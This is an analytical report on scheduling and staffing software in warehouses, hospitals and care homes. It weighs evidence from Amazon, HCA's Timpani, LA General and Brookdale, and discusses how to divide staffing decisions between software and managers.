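The most recent case, and the one most like same-day moves of nurses between wards, comes from Amazon's warehouses. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) describes Full Facility Load Balancing, a tool that rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. In July 2026 Business Insider reported, from internal documents and messages, that managers were ignoring the tool's recommendations, asking engineers to switch off automatic controls, and working around the system.

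The documents projected that the software would save nearly seven million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 per hour, so the projected savings appear to come almost entirely from reduced labour. Amazon disputes the figures and says they came from hypothetical models. Either way, they are forecasts, and no one has published a comparison of warehouses with and without the software.

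Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) reports managers' specific objections to the software. They said that it overreacted to brief dips in package volume and recommended cutting staff, and that it pulled people out of areas with urgent work. One said that its staff moves left packages circulating around the building instead of being processed the first time. Another questioned whether it accounted for a tall, strong colleague being much better at one physically demanding job than a small colleague of 67. *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that workers sometimes couldn't accept a new task while two systems synchronised.

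Better software could fix several of these faults. A ten-hour shift contains about 200 three-minute checks, and a program that reacts to each one without accounting for the disruption of moving people will move them in response to random variation. Requiring volume to stay low for 20 minutes before anyone moves would prevent much of this, but would also delay the response to a real drop. Differences between workers are harder to account for, because Amazon would have to record and update how well each person does each job, and employees might reasonably object to that.

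Some managers also wanted to keep more people in their own areas to protect their output. According to IT之家, Amazon's documents also describe overstaffing at some sites and changes to time records that concealed hours. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* attributes the resistance mainly to distrust of the recommendations, but even a manager who trusted them completely would have a reason to keep a spare worker if she were judged on her own area's results.

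Amazon concluded that good recommendations weren't enough without a way to enforce them. It wrote in one planning document that "hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026", and its measures of success included fewer manual changes to staffing. When the company first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

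Amazon says the report's premise is wrong. By its account, the tools are in a pilot at a few American sites, managers still make the final decisions, and the quotations come from an early planning document and a channel with only a few managers. The reports therefore show that Amazon considered and tried enforcement, but they don't show that its warehouses now run that way. They also rely on one outlet's selection of internal documents, so they can't show how common the complaints were.

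Amazon's planners wrote in the documents that without enforcement they couldn't truly measure the algorithm's accuracy. They have a point, because the company can't learn what a recommendation would have achieved if managers don't carry it out. But if it enforces every recommendation, it never learns when managers would have done better.

A fairer test would enforce the software's recommendations on a random half of shifts, leave managers free to change them on the other half, and ask managers on every shift what they would have changed. If enforcement moved packages faster overall, but more slowly on shifts where managers objected that an area was about to become busy, Amazon could keep the software's moves in general and add that information to it. Amazon would miss this if it counted manual changes and treated a fall in the number as a success, because the number falls just as much when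 managers stop making useful changes as when they stop making harmful ones.

### What carries over to wards

Some of this evidence should transfer to hospitals because it concerns people and information more than shops. Ward managers also have better information than the software when it has little past data, have more to check on busy days, and feel a shortage in their own area more than one elsewhere. But the evidence is a poor guide to the size of the effects on a ward, since even two spare-parts experiments gave results almost 11 percentage points apart, a 5.77% loss and a 4.92% gain.

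The most obvious difference between stores and wards is in the consequences of an error. A store that orders one brake pad too few loses a sale, and thousands of such errors average out within weeks. On a ward, a few bad shifts may account for almost all the harm. Suppose a cautious manager adds a nurse to every shift at a cost of £300, and on one shift in 200 that nurse prevents harm that the hospital values at £100,000. Her overrides are worth £500 a shift on average, which is more than they cost. Yet a trial of 100 shifts would have a 61% chance of including none of the shifts on which the extra nurse prevents harm, and her overrides would then appear to be a pure loss.

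In that trial, a manager who adds a nurse unnecessarily would look the same as one whose extra nurse guards against a disaster, and could always say that the disaster hasn't happened yet. Retail experiments settle such arguments with large numbers of ordinary decisions, more than a single ward can supply.

Differences in skill probably make a manager's private information more valuable on wards than in warehouses. A warehouse can often fill a gap with any available worker. A ward may be able to borrow from six free nurses in neighbouring departments, only one of whom can look after a patient on a ventilator. If the software counts only how many nurses are free, a manager who knows their skills will have to override it often. But qualifications are easy to store in a database, and software can then check them more reliably than a tired manager at 5 a.m. The manager's advantage then shrinks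 to knowing things like which nurses are confident, what they have practised recently and who works well together.

Overrides are also easier to undo when staff are interchangeable. If Amazon moves the wrong person, it may move someone else at the next check, three minutes later. A hospital that sends its only suitable nurse to another ward may need half an hour for handovers before it can bring her back, and patients will have met two new nurses by then. Good performance from software that corrects itself every few minutes is therefore weak evidence for letting it move nurses.

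Outcome measurement is the hardest part of the retail approach to apply to hospital wards. Zara could show its managers the revenue from their own decisions, which gave them a reason to trust or reconsider the tool. Ward managers get no such figure. Even in shops, sales are an incomplete measure, because the till doesn't record customers who see the queue and leave. Much more goes unrecorded on a ward, including most of what nurses do to prevent problems.

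Hospitals could still copy the record-keeping that made the retail studies possible. The grocery retailer's five years of records could support a study of overrides because the company had kept the software's schedule as well as the manager's. A hospital that saves only the final roster cannot make that comparison later. For each recommendation, a hospital would need to log the software's forecast, the recommended staffing level, the manager's change and her reason for it, and the actual staffing afterwards. It should also separately record changes that nobody could carry out, because a refused redeployment and an unavailable nurse look the same on the final roster.

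## Scheduling software in hospitals and care homes

Few hospitals publish what their scheduling software recommended and how managers responded, so outsiders have to judge software in daily use from customer surveys, employers' own figures, nurses' testimony and newspaper investigations. These sources often seem to contradict each other, sometimes only because they measure different things.

### Forecasts that hospitals left switched off

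A hospital can reject automated forecasts entirely by leaving the feature off. KLAS Research, a firm that rates health-care software, interviewed more than 300 executives, directors and nursing leaders about scheduling tools from nine vendors. *KLAS*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only half of the customers of ShiftWizard, GE Healthcare and Change Healthcare used the predictive features, while the rest preferred a more manual process.

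Customers gave ShiftWizard's predictive features 8 out of 9 for accuracy, so inaccurate forecasts aren't an obvious explanation. But that score comes from seven customers, and hospitals that found the forecasts useless may have stopped using them before anyone asked for a rating. Respondents often said that the predictions were only as good as the data and the people managing them. A hospital that doesn't keep its records of leave and skills up to date may therefore get little from a forecast that works well elsewhere.

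KLAS concluded from customers' opinions that human expertise was still more valuable than modelling, but it did not test managers' forecasts against the software's. The survey covers Kronos, which merged with another company in 2020 and changed its name, so the software it rated is probably at least six years old and is a poor guide to the products of 2026.

### How HCA's Timpani builds a roster

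HCA Healthcare, the largest hospital chain in the United States, put one scheduling system, Timpani, into most of its hospitals. It developed Timpani with the data company Palantir and launched it at nine sites in 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules* describes the early version, in which each nurse has a profile that lists their preferences and the roles they can fill. Timpani combines these profiles with predictions of patient numbers to generate a roster, which a manager reviews.

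HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) adds that Timpani uses thousands of inputs and goes through millions of scenarios to find the best roster for the unit. It is supposed to give each shift a suitable mix of experience and qualifications. Nurses enter requests, see who they will be working with and pick up extra shifts through a mobile app.

HCA Healthcare has described Timpani's roster generator as a "rules-based logic algorithm", although news reports call Timpani AI. HCA's description sounds closer to conventional optimisation than to a language model. If so, when a nurse doesn't get the day off she asked for, it is probably because granting it would have incurred a larger penalty than refusing it, for example by leaving a shift empty. Changing the penalties might resolve some complaints.

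El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that HCA now uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, by the company's own count. HCA's strongest claim for the tool is that it saves time. In 2023 the company said that managers had spent 10 to 20 hours a month on rosters and now spent one. Michael Schlosser, the HCA executive in charge of its digital projects, gives a more modest figure of two to three hours per scheduling cycle in *HCA Healthcare’s strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, and says that more than 1,000 nursing departments use the tool.

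If the 2023 saving held in 1,000 departments, managers would have 9,000 to 19,000 more hours a month for other work, equivalent to 55 to 120 full-time jobs. Chesaney Leach, who directs medical and surgical services at an HCA hospital, says she uses the time to talk to staff and help with patients. She also promised her nurses that she would review the rosters herself.

Schlosser also credits Timpani with better retention and less use of expensive contract nurses, and HCA says it met 98% of requests for days off. The time saving is easy to believe, but the changes in retention and contract labour are harder to attribute to Timpani, because both also depend on pay, the local job market and the end of the pandemic. An employer's figures, if accurate, can show what happened in its hospitals, but showing that the software was the cause requires a comparison.

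### What nurses told Wired and the AI Now Institute

In October 2026, nurses at several HCA hospitals gave Wired a very different account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, had requested 50 specific 12-hour shifts over four months. She said Timpani assigned her different ones more than half the time, often three days in a row. Five nurses at other locations told Wired that people were unhappy there too.

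The nurses alleged that Timpani routinely scheduled too few people, or too few experienced ones, particularly on Sundays. Retzloff, who has ten years' experience, described recent shifts that she worked with four junior nurses and no other senior one. By her account, the sickest patients had to wait while she helped the other four with easier cases.

According to the nurses, some local managers could edit Timpani's rosters at first. Problem shifts now have to go to a central team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the people involved. Retzloff and Lee Barker, a nurse at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri, said that when the team refuses an appeal, attempts to swap the shift succeed only about half the time. Even a successful swap doesn't fix an understaffed shift, because it only replaces one nurse with another.

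Wells and Park collected similar complaints for their AI Now Institute report in November 2026. They held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, all of them union members. 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the report, lists nurses' complaints about Timpani: six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave, and one roster that left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. The AI Now report opens with a story about a fictional nurse who can't find anyone able to override the software. The appeals process that nurses described to Wired shows how this could happen to a real nurse.

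HCA replies that nursing leaders, not Timpani, make the final scheduling decisions. Its spokesperson, Harlow Sumerford, denied that the tool is designed to cut staffing at patients' expense. He said HCA wants to staff each shift with people who have the right skills and experience, while considering their preferences, and that it keeps improving Timpani in response to nurses' feedback. In reply to the AI Now report, the company said nobody can judge the software by the opinions of 16 union members.

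HCA is right that 16 people can't show how common a problem is, and Wells and Park acknowledge this. The company employs about 100,000 nurses, so even a fault that affected 1% of them would give the union 1,000 people with a real complaint. But testimony can establish that something happened, and often how. Anyone with a roster can check whether it contains six shifts in a row, and HCA could easily demonstrate whether a ward manager can still edit one. Its statement about nursing leaders doesn't settle whether ward managers have that power, because it would also be true if the leaders who decide all worked in Nashville.

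Public protests are weaker evidence about Timpani itself. National Nurses United, the union to which Retzloff and Barker belong, held protests in May and August 2026. WGCU's *Protest targets Palantir software at HCA hospitals* (2026) reports that nurses from HCA facilities across the country demonstrated in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports the nurses' claim that the app is meant to cut staffing. Many of the protesters also object to Palantir's work for immigration authorities and the armed forces, and no improvement in scheduling would resolve that objection.

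The much-repeated complaint that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" may be second-hand. Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* quotes it from Rebecca Speas, a cardiac nurse. But another nurse at an HCA hospital in North Carolina told Wired that she and her colleagues would fight any attempt to introduce the software there. If the two work at the same hospital, Speas was describing what she had heard from nurses elsewhere.

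### How both sides' figures could be right

HCA says that it meets 98% or more of requests, while Retzloff says that she gets fewer than half of hers. HCA's figure covers days that nurses asked *not* to work, which it calls red days. Retzloff's covers shifts that she asked to work. A program could give a nurse every red day off and still not give her most of the shifts she asked for.

There is a similar gap on red days. HCA says that Timpani schedules nurses on 1% of them on average. Barker says that less than a year after Timpani arrived, essentially every nurse at the psychiatric centre had been scheduled on one, which was unheard of before. Suppose each nurse requests five red days a month, or 60 a year, and each request has the same 1% chance of failing. The share of nurses who lose at least one in a year is

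$$1 - 0.99^{60} \approx 45\%.$$

A 1% failure rate would affect nearly half the staff within a year. A 5% rate would affect 95% of them, and one centre could easily have that rate while the average across 130 hospitals is 1%. HCA's 99% figure also lacks a baseline. If head nurses used to grant every red day, as Barker says they did at the Missouri centre, 99% is a decline.

Nurses' requests might explain some of the short staffing on Sundays. If most of a ward's nurses ask for Sunday off, a program that grants nearly all requests will have few people left to schedule. HCA could then report excellent figures on red days because Sundays are short-staffed. To fix this, it would have to hire more weekend staff or refuse more requests, and either would have drawbacks elsewhere.

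Schlosser also writes that more than 98% of schedules include a mix of skill and experience. A shift with Retzloff, who has ten years' experience, and four junior colleagues does include a mix, but whether HCA would count it as a success depends on how the company defines the term. A more useful measure would be how often the roster met a stated minimum, such as two experienced critical care nurses on every shift.

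Even the time saving is open to dispute, because nurses say they now spend more time trading shifts and filing appeals. A fair count has to include their time as well as the manager's. In a department of 30 nurses, an extra 18 to 38 minutes per nurse per month would cancel the 9 to 19 hours the manager saves.

### Records that could settle the dispute

A nurse on a thin shift can see that colleagues are missing, but not why. Let $N$ be the number of nurses that the patients need, $T$ the software's target, $R$ the number on the published roster and $P$ the number who turn up. The shortage is

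$$N - P = (N-T) + (T-R) + (R-P).$$

Suppose a Sunday shift needs eight nurses, Timpani's target is seven, the roster has six and one calls in sick. The shift is three nurses short because the target was one too low, the hospital couldn't fill one place, and one nurse was ill. Only the low target is clearly the software's fault. If HCA published the target $T$, the number rostered $R$ and the number present $P$ for every shift, outsiders could see how much of a shortage came from unfilled places and how much from absence. They would still need an estimate of the number needed, $N$, that doesn't come from Timpani.

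| Disputed point | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Shifts are too thin | Target, rostered and actual nurses on every shift, and the rule behind the target |
| Shifts lack experienced nurses | Experience of everyone on each shift, set against a minimum chosen in advance |
| Timpani disregards requests | Red days and requested shifts, counted separately for each nurse, before and after adoption |
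| Nobody local can override it | Every edit and appeal, with who made it, the reason, the answer and the waiting time |
| Timpani saves time | Hours that managers *and* nurses spend on rosters, swaps and appeals |

HCA could also find out whether Timpani improved retention, because it introduced the software in waves. Suppose turnover fell from 20% to 15% at hospitals using Timpani, and from 20% to 17% over the same period at similar hospitals still waiting for it. About two of the five percentage points could then be due to Timpani, and the other three would have happened anyway. The same comparison would test Barker's claim that workplace injuries rose in the first 12 months.

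Outsiders can't make these comparisons without HCA's records. National Nurses United says the company has rejected its requests for information about the technology. The union at Barker's centre, which has about 500 nurses, filed a grievance over scheduling preferences. The grievance is likely to go to arbitration, and an arbitrator may want to see some of the figures.

The data behind Timpani's older rosters may no longer exist. Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company in July 2026, alleging that it fired her for raising concerns about Timpani. She says HCA routinely deleted the data the tool uses to build rosters, which made it impossible to audit how well it worked. HCA had not formally responded in court when Wired published its report.

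### Better figures at Los Angeles General

Los Angeles General Medical Center had a much better experience with the system that replaced its paper forms between 2021 and 2023. The system, called ASTER (Acuity, Scheduling, Time, Employee Resources), lets nurses see their shifts on a phone, request time off, pick up extra work and swap directly with colleagues. It also measures patients' acuity and sends alerts when a unit needs help. LA General's *A Better Schedule, A Stronger Team* summarises a study by the hospital's own nursing administrators, who surveyed more than 1,100 nurses and other staff before and after the change. The summary doesn't mention AI.

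| Share of staff who agreed | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with their schedule | 46% | 54% | +8 |
| Schedule fits family needs | 41% | 49% | +8 |
| Scheduling is fair | 38% | 50% | +12 |
| Schedule supports good care | 41% | 55% | +14 |
| Satisfied with the job overall | 31% | 45% | +14 |

More inpatient nurses agreed that there were enough staff to provide good care. Turnover fell from nearly 22% in 2022 to just above 10%.

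These changes are too large to be sampling noise. If 550 people had answered each survey, chance would typically move the difference between them by about three points. The cause of the improvement is much less clear. Job satisfaction rose by 14 points but satisfaction with schedules rose by only eight, although ASTER changed schedules most directly. Something else, such as the end of the pandemic's worst pressures, probably also made people happier at work.

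Staff turnover can also raise a survey score, even if no nurse changes their mind. Suppose 46 of 100 nurses are satisfied with their schedules. Sixteen dissatisfied nurses leave, and the hospital hires 16 new ones, half of whom are satisfied. The score is now 54%, as in the table. At 22% annual turnover, 16 nurses would leave in less than a year. Surveying the same nurses each time would rule out this effect.

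The turnover figures have a separate problem because 2022 fell in the middle of the rollout. Nurse turnover was also unusually high across American hospitals that year, so some decline was likely even without new software. The hospital's summary mentions no comparison group. If some units adopted ASTER in 2021 and others in 2023, the hospital could still check whether satisfaction and retention improved first in the units that adopted it first.

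Before-and-after figures like these can show that conditions improved, but not how much of the improvement ASTER produced. They are still evidence against the idea that nurses resent scheduling software as such. LA General attributes the success partly to involving frontline nurses in the design, but HCA says it also consulted nurses before building Timpani. A clearer difference is that ASTER lets nurses arrange more for themselves, while HCA's nurses describe having to appeal to strangers.

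### Brookdale and the stopwatch

The most serious claims that an algorithm set staffing too low come from assisted living. Brookdale Senior Living, the largest operator of homes for older people in the United States, with about 650 communities, used a system called Service Alignment to plan staffing. *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (Currier, 2024) quotes an April 2024 Washington Post investigation, which reported that about 20 years earlier executives had used stopwatches to time caregivers as they made beds, changed residents and did other tasks, and had fed the timings into a program. The system is a formula based on measured averages and is very different from the AI of 2026.

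The Washington Post reviewed company documents and interviewed more than 35 current and former employees. Senior Housing News' *New Washington Post Investigation Centers on Brookdale Senior Living Staffing Algorithm* (2024) reports that managers had repeatedly complained that the algorithm underestimated the work. McKnight's Senior Living lists the alleged results as missed showers, uncleaned rooms, and too little supervision of vulnerable people. According to the Post's text, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, several managers said they quit or lost their jobs after objecting. One of them, Patricia McNeal, had overseen Brookdale homes in Ohio and Florida for six years. She said the company told managers to hire to the staffing level the program calculated, although she could see it wasn't enough.

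A formula based on task times can underestimate the staff needed even when every timing is accurate. Suppose residents in a home call for help 20 times in an eight-hour night, at random moments, and each call takes 15 minutes. That is five hours of work, so one caregiver appears to be enough. But she is busy for well over half the night, and a resident who calls during that time has to wait. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 12.5 minutes with one caregiver and about one minute with two. A manager in the building would see residents waiting when only one caregiver is on duty, which an analyst would miss by adding up minutes and concluding that a second would be idle most of the night.

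Brookdale disputes the Post's account. According to NASGA (2025), the company said that it created the algorithm to identify the best ways of meeting residents' needs, and that the program did not dictate maximum staffing or determine the cost of care. LTCCC's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2024), from a group that campaigns for better long-term care, notes that when Brookdale introduced the system, its chief executive at the time said that one of the main goals was to "make sure that we don't over-staff". That goal is reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when the company tracks spare staff hours carefully and barely tracks how long residents wait for help.

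The Brookdale testimony is stronger than interviews alone because managers told their superiors in writing that they needed more people while they were running the homes, with no lawsuit or newspaper story in mind. Even so, managers who complained were more likely to speak to a reporter than managers who were content, and a manager may ask for more staff than her residents need. Comparing staffing records and residents' outcomes in homes that followed the program with those in homes that exceeded it would show whether the managers' or the program's staffing estimates were right more often.

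The courts have not supplied that comparison so far. In *Stiner v. Brookdale Senior Living*, a California case over staffing that began in 2017, a federal judge in 2023 refused to let some of the claims proceed as a class action because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the company's communities were similarly staffed. NASGA reports another ruling in the summer of 2024. The 2023 decision was about whether residents could sue together, so it didn't determine whether any home had enough staff. The variation between homes is consistent with Brookdale's claim that the program imposed no maximum, but also with a program that set a tight limit everywhere while some homes struggled to fill even the posts it allowed.

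### Whether anyone could use the override

HCA and Brookdale both say that people, not software, made their staffing decisions. In practice, people can override the software only if they have the authority and the time, know enough about the ward or home, and don't suffer for doing it.

| | HCA | Brookdale |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | HCA says nursing leaders decide; nurses say a central team rules on appeals | The company says the program set no maximum; a manager says she had to hire for its number |
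| **Knowledge** | Local managers know the ward; nurses say the central team doesn't talk to them | Managers saw the residents and their needs |
| **Time** | No published figure for how long an appeal takes | Probably enough, since the program guided hiring |
| **Budget** | Nurses say the aim is to cut staffing; HCA denies it | Avoiding overstaffing was a stated goal, and some managers say they lost their jobs after objecting |

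It makes sense to give a central team some authority, because it can see shortages across many wards and stop a manager from keeping spare nurses or giving her favourites the best shifts. But if the team doesn't speak to the ward, it has roughly the same information as the software. It can catch a broken rule, but it won't know, for example, that one of the two "experienced" nurses on Sunday has just come back from a year's leave.

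A slow process also reduces the number of overrides people attempt. Suppose a manager can edit a roster in two minutes, while an appeal takes 20 and one appeal in four succeeds. Fixing a shift by appeal would then take an average of 80 minutes of work, compared with two minutes by editing. Most managers would save appeals for the worst cases. Adherence to the software's rosters would rise sharply even though the rosters were no better.

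A formal say in choosing software doesn't ensure that nurses can change the schedules it produces. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports three-year contracts from October 2024 that give HCA nurses in six states a say in how the company introduces technology such as AI. By 2026, some members of the same union were complaining that they couldn't get a single shift changed. At Hartford Hospital, by contrast, nurse leaders used their power to refuse a whole staffing plan before it went live.

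Even a manager with authority needs to know what the software counted. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reports that union nurses at Kaiser, a large American health system, said its workload measure left out time-consuming jobs such as preparing chemotherapy. A nurse who knows about such an omission has a specific reason to ask for more staff. By contrast, an intensive care nurse in Michael Kennedy and Isobel Cockerell's *I'm a neurology ICU nurse* says his hospital's software gave patients an acuity score that had no upper limit and that nobody understood. Nurses could no longer use a score to argue that a patient needed a dedicated nurse.

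*Risky Business* reports a National Nurses United survey in which about half of the nurses said that their facilities used algorithms to determine patient acuity. About two-thirds said that the computed score didn't match their own assessment, and 29% said that they couldn't override it when they disagreed. These percentages are rough estimates of how common such problems are, because the union opposes much of this technology and its members may not be typical. A mismatch doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right about acuity, but nurses are well placed to report whether they can override a score.

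An appeal that takes three days can work for a roster that starts next month, but it is too slow for tomorrow's shift. Software can also remove the spare staff who give a ward time to react, and without them on site, overriding the software during an emergency can't help much. In National Nurses United (2024), nurses say that their hospital cut the hours of resource nurses after it adopted a system called Clairvia. Resource nurses have no patients of their own and step in when, for example, somebody arrives with a stroke. The nurses say that when they objected, management answered that it would staff only for the patients it had at that moment.

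Budgets can make managers reluctant to use authority they do have. If a company compares each manager's staffing hours with the software's target every month, each extra person she brings in counts as overspending, while any fall that person prevents doesn't appear in a report. Even a manager who is sure the target is wrong can expect to look bad at her job for exceeding it, so she may save her objections for when something goes badly wrong. By McNeal's account, she had years of experience and could see that residents needed more staff, but she couldn't act on this without permission to hire.

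## Ways of dividing decisions between software and managers

Besides following or overriding the software's recommendation, a manager might correct the facts behind it, change it within limits, or take over only the shifts that the software handles badly. Managers have very different amounts of time to think about posts, rosters and same-day gaps, so most hospitals will need more than one arrangement.

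### Editing the roster or correcting its inputs

Most commonly, software drafts the roster and the manager edits it before publication. This works best when the draft is nearly right and the manager's changes don't affect each other. The most encouraging evidence comes from the grocery study, in which store managers could raise productivity by changing computed schedules. Duke's operating-theatre schedulers, however, achieved only a little over a third of the improvement possible with the model.

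An edit that fixes one problem can also break another rule, as the Japanese head nurse found. In the six-nurse example, Dan works on Thursday although he asked for the day off. Suppose his manager learns that he has a medical appointment and can't come. Chloe is the only other experienced nurse who hasn't asked for Thursday off, so the manager moves her from the night shift to the day shift. But Chloe worked Wednesday night and has to rest during the day, and moving her leaves nobody in charge on Thursday night.

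Alternatively, the manager enters "Dan can't work Thursday" and the software recomputes the roster. It can swap Ben's and Dan's weeks, which covers every shift and keeps the score at 20.

The same approach works for staffing levels, where the manager would enter four extra admissions instead of asking for an extra nurse. The best evidence for it is the experiment in which spare-parts merchants raised profits by correcting a forecast, though it wasn't run in a hospital.

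Correcting inputs fails when the software has no field for what the manager knows, for example, that a new graduate has lost confidence after a bad week. Managers may also learn which entries produce an extra nurse, and enter four admissions when they expect two. The hospital can easily detect this padding, though, because it knows the next day how many patients arrived. Recomputing the schedule can also change the shifts of people unrelated to the correction, unless the program penalizes changes.

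### Limits and recorded reasons

A hospital can let managers change a recommendation by up to a set amount, or by any amount if they record a reason. Ideally, this discourages overrides based on a vague feeling and allows those based on a fact. The evidence is indirect, because none of the hospital studies in this report tested either rule. In laboratory experiments, people used a model more when they could adjust it slightly, and Zalando could predict which human price changes were likely to be good.

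A limit would also block the large change that a bed closure requires, so it needs an exception that works at 5 a.m., such as a senior nurse on call who can approve a larger change.

Managers who are required to give a reason may do so without much thought. If the menu includes "clinical need", managers in a hurry will choose it nearly every time. A form is more useful if managers have to enter a reason that another person could check later, such as "two patients need constant watching" or "lift out of order, so every transfer takes two nurses".

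Allen and colleagues recommend structured templates for recording what affects a ward's need for staff. The Welsh forms they studied, which hospitals use to review a ward's posts, left relatively little space for professional judgement. All six organisations trained nurses extensively in scoring workload, but only one had formal guidance on how to put professional judgement into words. A form shouldn't require numbers, because much of what nurses wanted to tell their directors couldn't be quantified.

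### Dividing shifts by expected error

Software could also decide routine shifts alone and pass the difficult ones to a manager. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, worked out how to choose which cases to pass on. Let $S$ be the cases that the software decides and $T$ those that people decide. The software's expected error on case $x$ is $g(x)$, and a person's is $f(x,k)$ after $k$ units of effort. With a total of $B$ units of effort available, the task is to minimise

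$$\sum_{x\in S} g(x)+\sum_{x\in T} f(x,k_x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x\in T}k_x\le B.$$

Suppose a manager has 40 minutes to set staffing levels for four shifts. The table gives invented expected errors, measured in nurses.

| Shift | Software | Manager, 10 minutes | Manager, 20 minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday day, ordinary | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | +0.6 |
| Tuesday night, ordinary | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
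| Thursday day, six beds closing | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Saturday night, newly opened unit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Total | 4.6 | 5.1 | – | – |

The software has a lower total error than the manager (4.6 against 5.1), so a hospital that had to use one of them for every decision would choose the software.

The best division leaves Monday and Tuesday to the software and gives the manager 20 minutes each for Thursday and Saturday, which reduces the total error to 2.7. It is found by calculating what Raghu and colleagues call a triage score for each shift, which is the manager's error with 20 minutes minus the software's error. The software takes the shifts with the highest scores. Raghu and colleagues repeat the calculation for different numbers of automated cases, because the manager has more time for each case when she has fewer cases.

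In the Saturday example, the manager is less accurate than the software when she has 10 minutes, but more accurate when she has 20. She gets the extra 10 minutes only because the software has taken the easy shifts.

Dividing the decisions can make sense even if people consider the software's errors worse than the manager's. If each software error counts three times as much, the errors under the split add up to 4.5, still below the 5.1 if she decides all four shifts.

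Raghu and colleagues tested the method on photographs of the eye, which doctors and a neural network checked for damage from diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the network's was about 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The doctors were more likely than the network to be right on only about 5% of images, so part of the gain came from having more doctors look at each image left to doctors.

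A simpler version uses only the software's uncertainty. If the software gives a probability $m$ that a patient needs a specialist, its uncertainty is $m(1-m)$, which is highest when $m$ is 50% and zero when the software is certain. Sorting by this figure identified a group, 35% of the images, on which the network made no errors. Predicting both the doctors' errors and the network's raised this share to 44%. The network could still make errors on such cases later, because even after 300 cases without a mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.

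If the software passed the manager only the shifts it was uncertain about, it would miss some of the most important cases on a ward. For example, if nobody has entered Thursday's bed closure, the software will classify Thursday as an easy shift. The manager therefore needs to be able to take over shifts that the software hasn't passed to her.

Hospitals would also find it harder to estimate the errors. Raghu and colleagues had several doctors' opinions on each test image, plus a grade that a group of doctors had agreed on after discussion. A ward has one manager's opinion and no independent measure of need. This matters because the gains were much larger when the researchers sorted images by the true errors than by predicted ones.

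### Designing advice around the manager's response

When software advises a manager, the accuracy of its advice affects the outcome only through what the manager decides. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, therefore suggest designing recommendations to produce the best final decisions. The most accurate recommendation may not do that, and sometimes it is best to give none.

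In their model, the recommendation $R$ can be yes, no or nothing. The manager would make decision $A$ without a recommendation, and $C$ is 1 if she would follow one and 0 if she would ignore it. Her final decision is

$$D=\begin{cases}R & \text{if there is a recommendation and } C=1,\\ A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the software recommends out of spite.

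Suppose a manager has to decide, for each of 100 shifts, whether to call in an extra nurse. On 60 shifts the answer is clear to her and she is right 95% of the time. On the other 40 she is guessing and is right half the time. The software is right 80% of the time on both kinds of shift, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers.

| Arrangement | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No advice | 77 |
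| Advice on every shift, always followed | 80 |
| Advice on every shift, followed on all unclear shifts and half the clear ones | 84.5 |
| Advice only on the 40 unclear shifts, always followed | 89 |

The software has the same accuracy in all of the last three rows. In the best arrangement, the manager gets no advice where it would only distract them from a good decision.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which each person made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They assigned people at random to different recommendation algorithms. The best one assumed that people would follow advice only when they were uncertain. People who used it made better decisions than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone. This complementarity is encouraging because it is uncommon. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles, only 16 of which found that people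 with algorithmic help did best.

To use this method, a hospital would need to know where its managers go wrong unaided. If they already staff the Monday after a holiday well but regularly underestimate demand on Sunday nights, the software should concentrate on Sunday nights. To collect this information, the hospital has to let managers make some decisions without advice.

A manager's response to one recommendation also depends on how the software behaves in general. If it gives advice only on difficult shifts, she may assume that a shift without advice is safe and stop thinking about it, which would lower the 95% in the example. Staffing a ward also differs from the hiring decisions in the study, which were yes-or-no choices about imaginary applicants whose ability the researchers knew. A ward manager chooses from many possible staffing levels, and nobody can tell her afterwards exactly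 how many nurses she needed.

### Software for the roster, people for the day

The hospitals that Allen and colleagues studied already relied more on data for slow decisions and more on judgement for same-day ones. A hospital could formalise this by having software build the roster weeks ahead, when there are many explicit rules to check, and having people make any changes on the day.

Nurses on the day also have options that staffing software usually doesn't include. The software searches for more nurses, but a ward can sometimes reduce the work instead. The nurses in the study grouped together patients who were at risk of falling so that fewer staff could watch them, asked doctors to switch medicines from a drip to tablets, and delayed transfers. They also borrowed specialist nurses and asked physiotherapists and other professionals to help.

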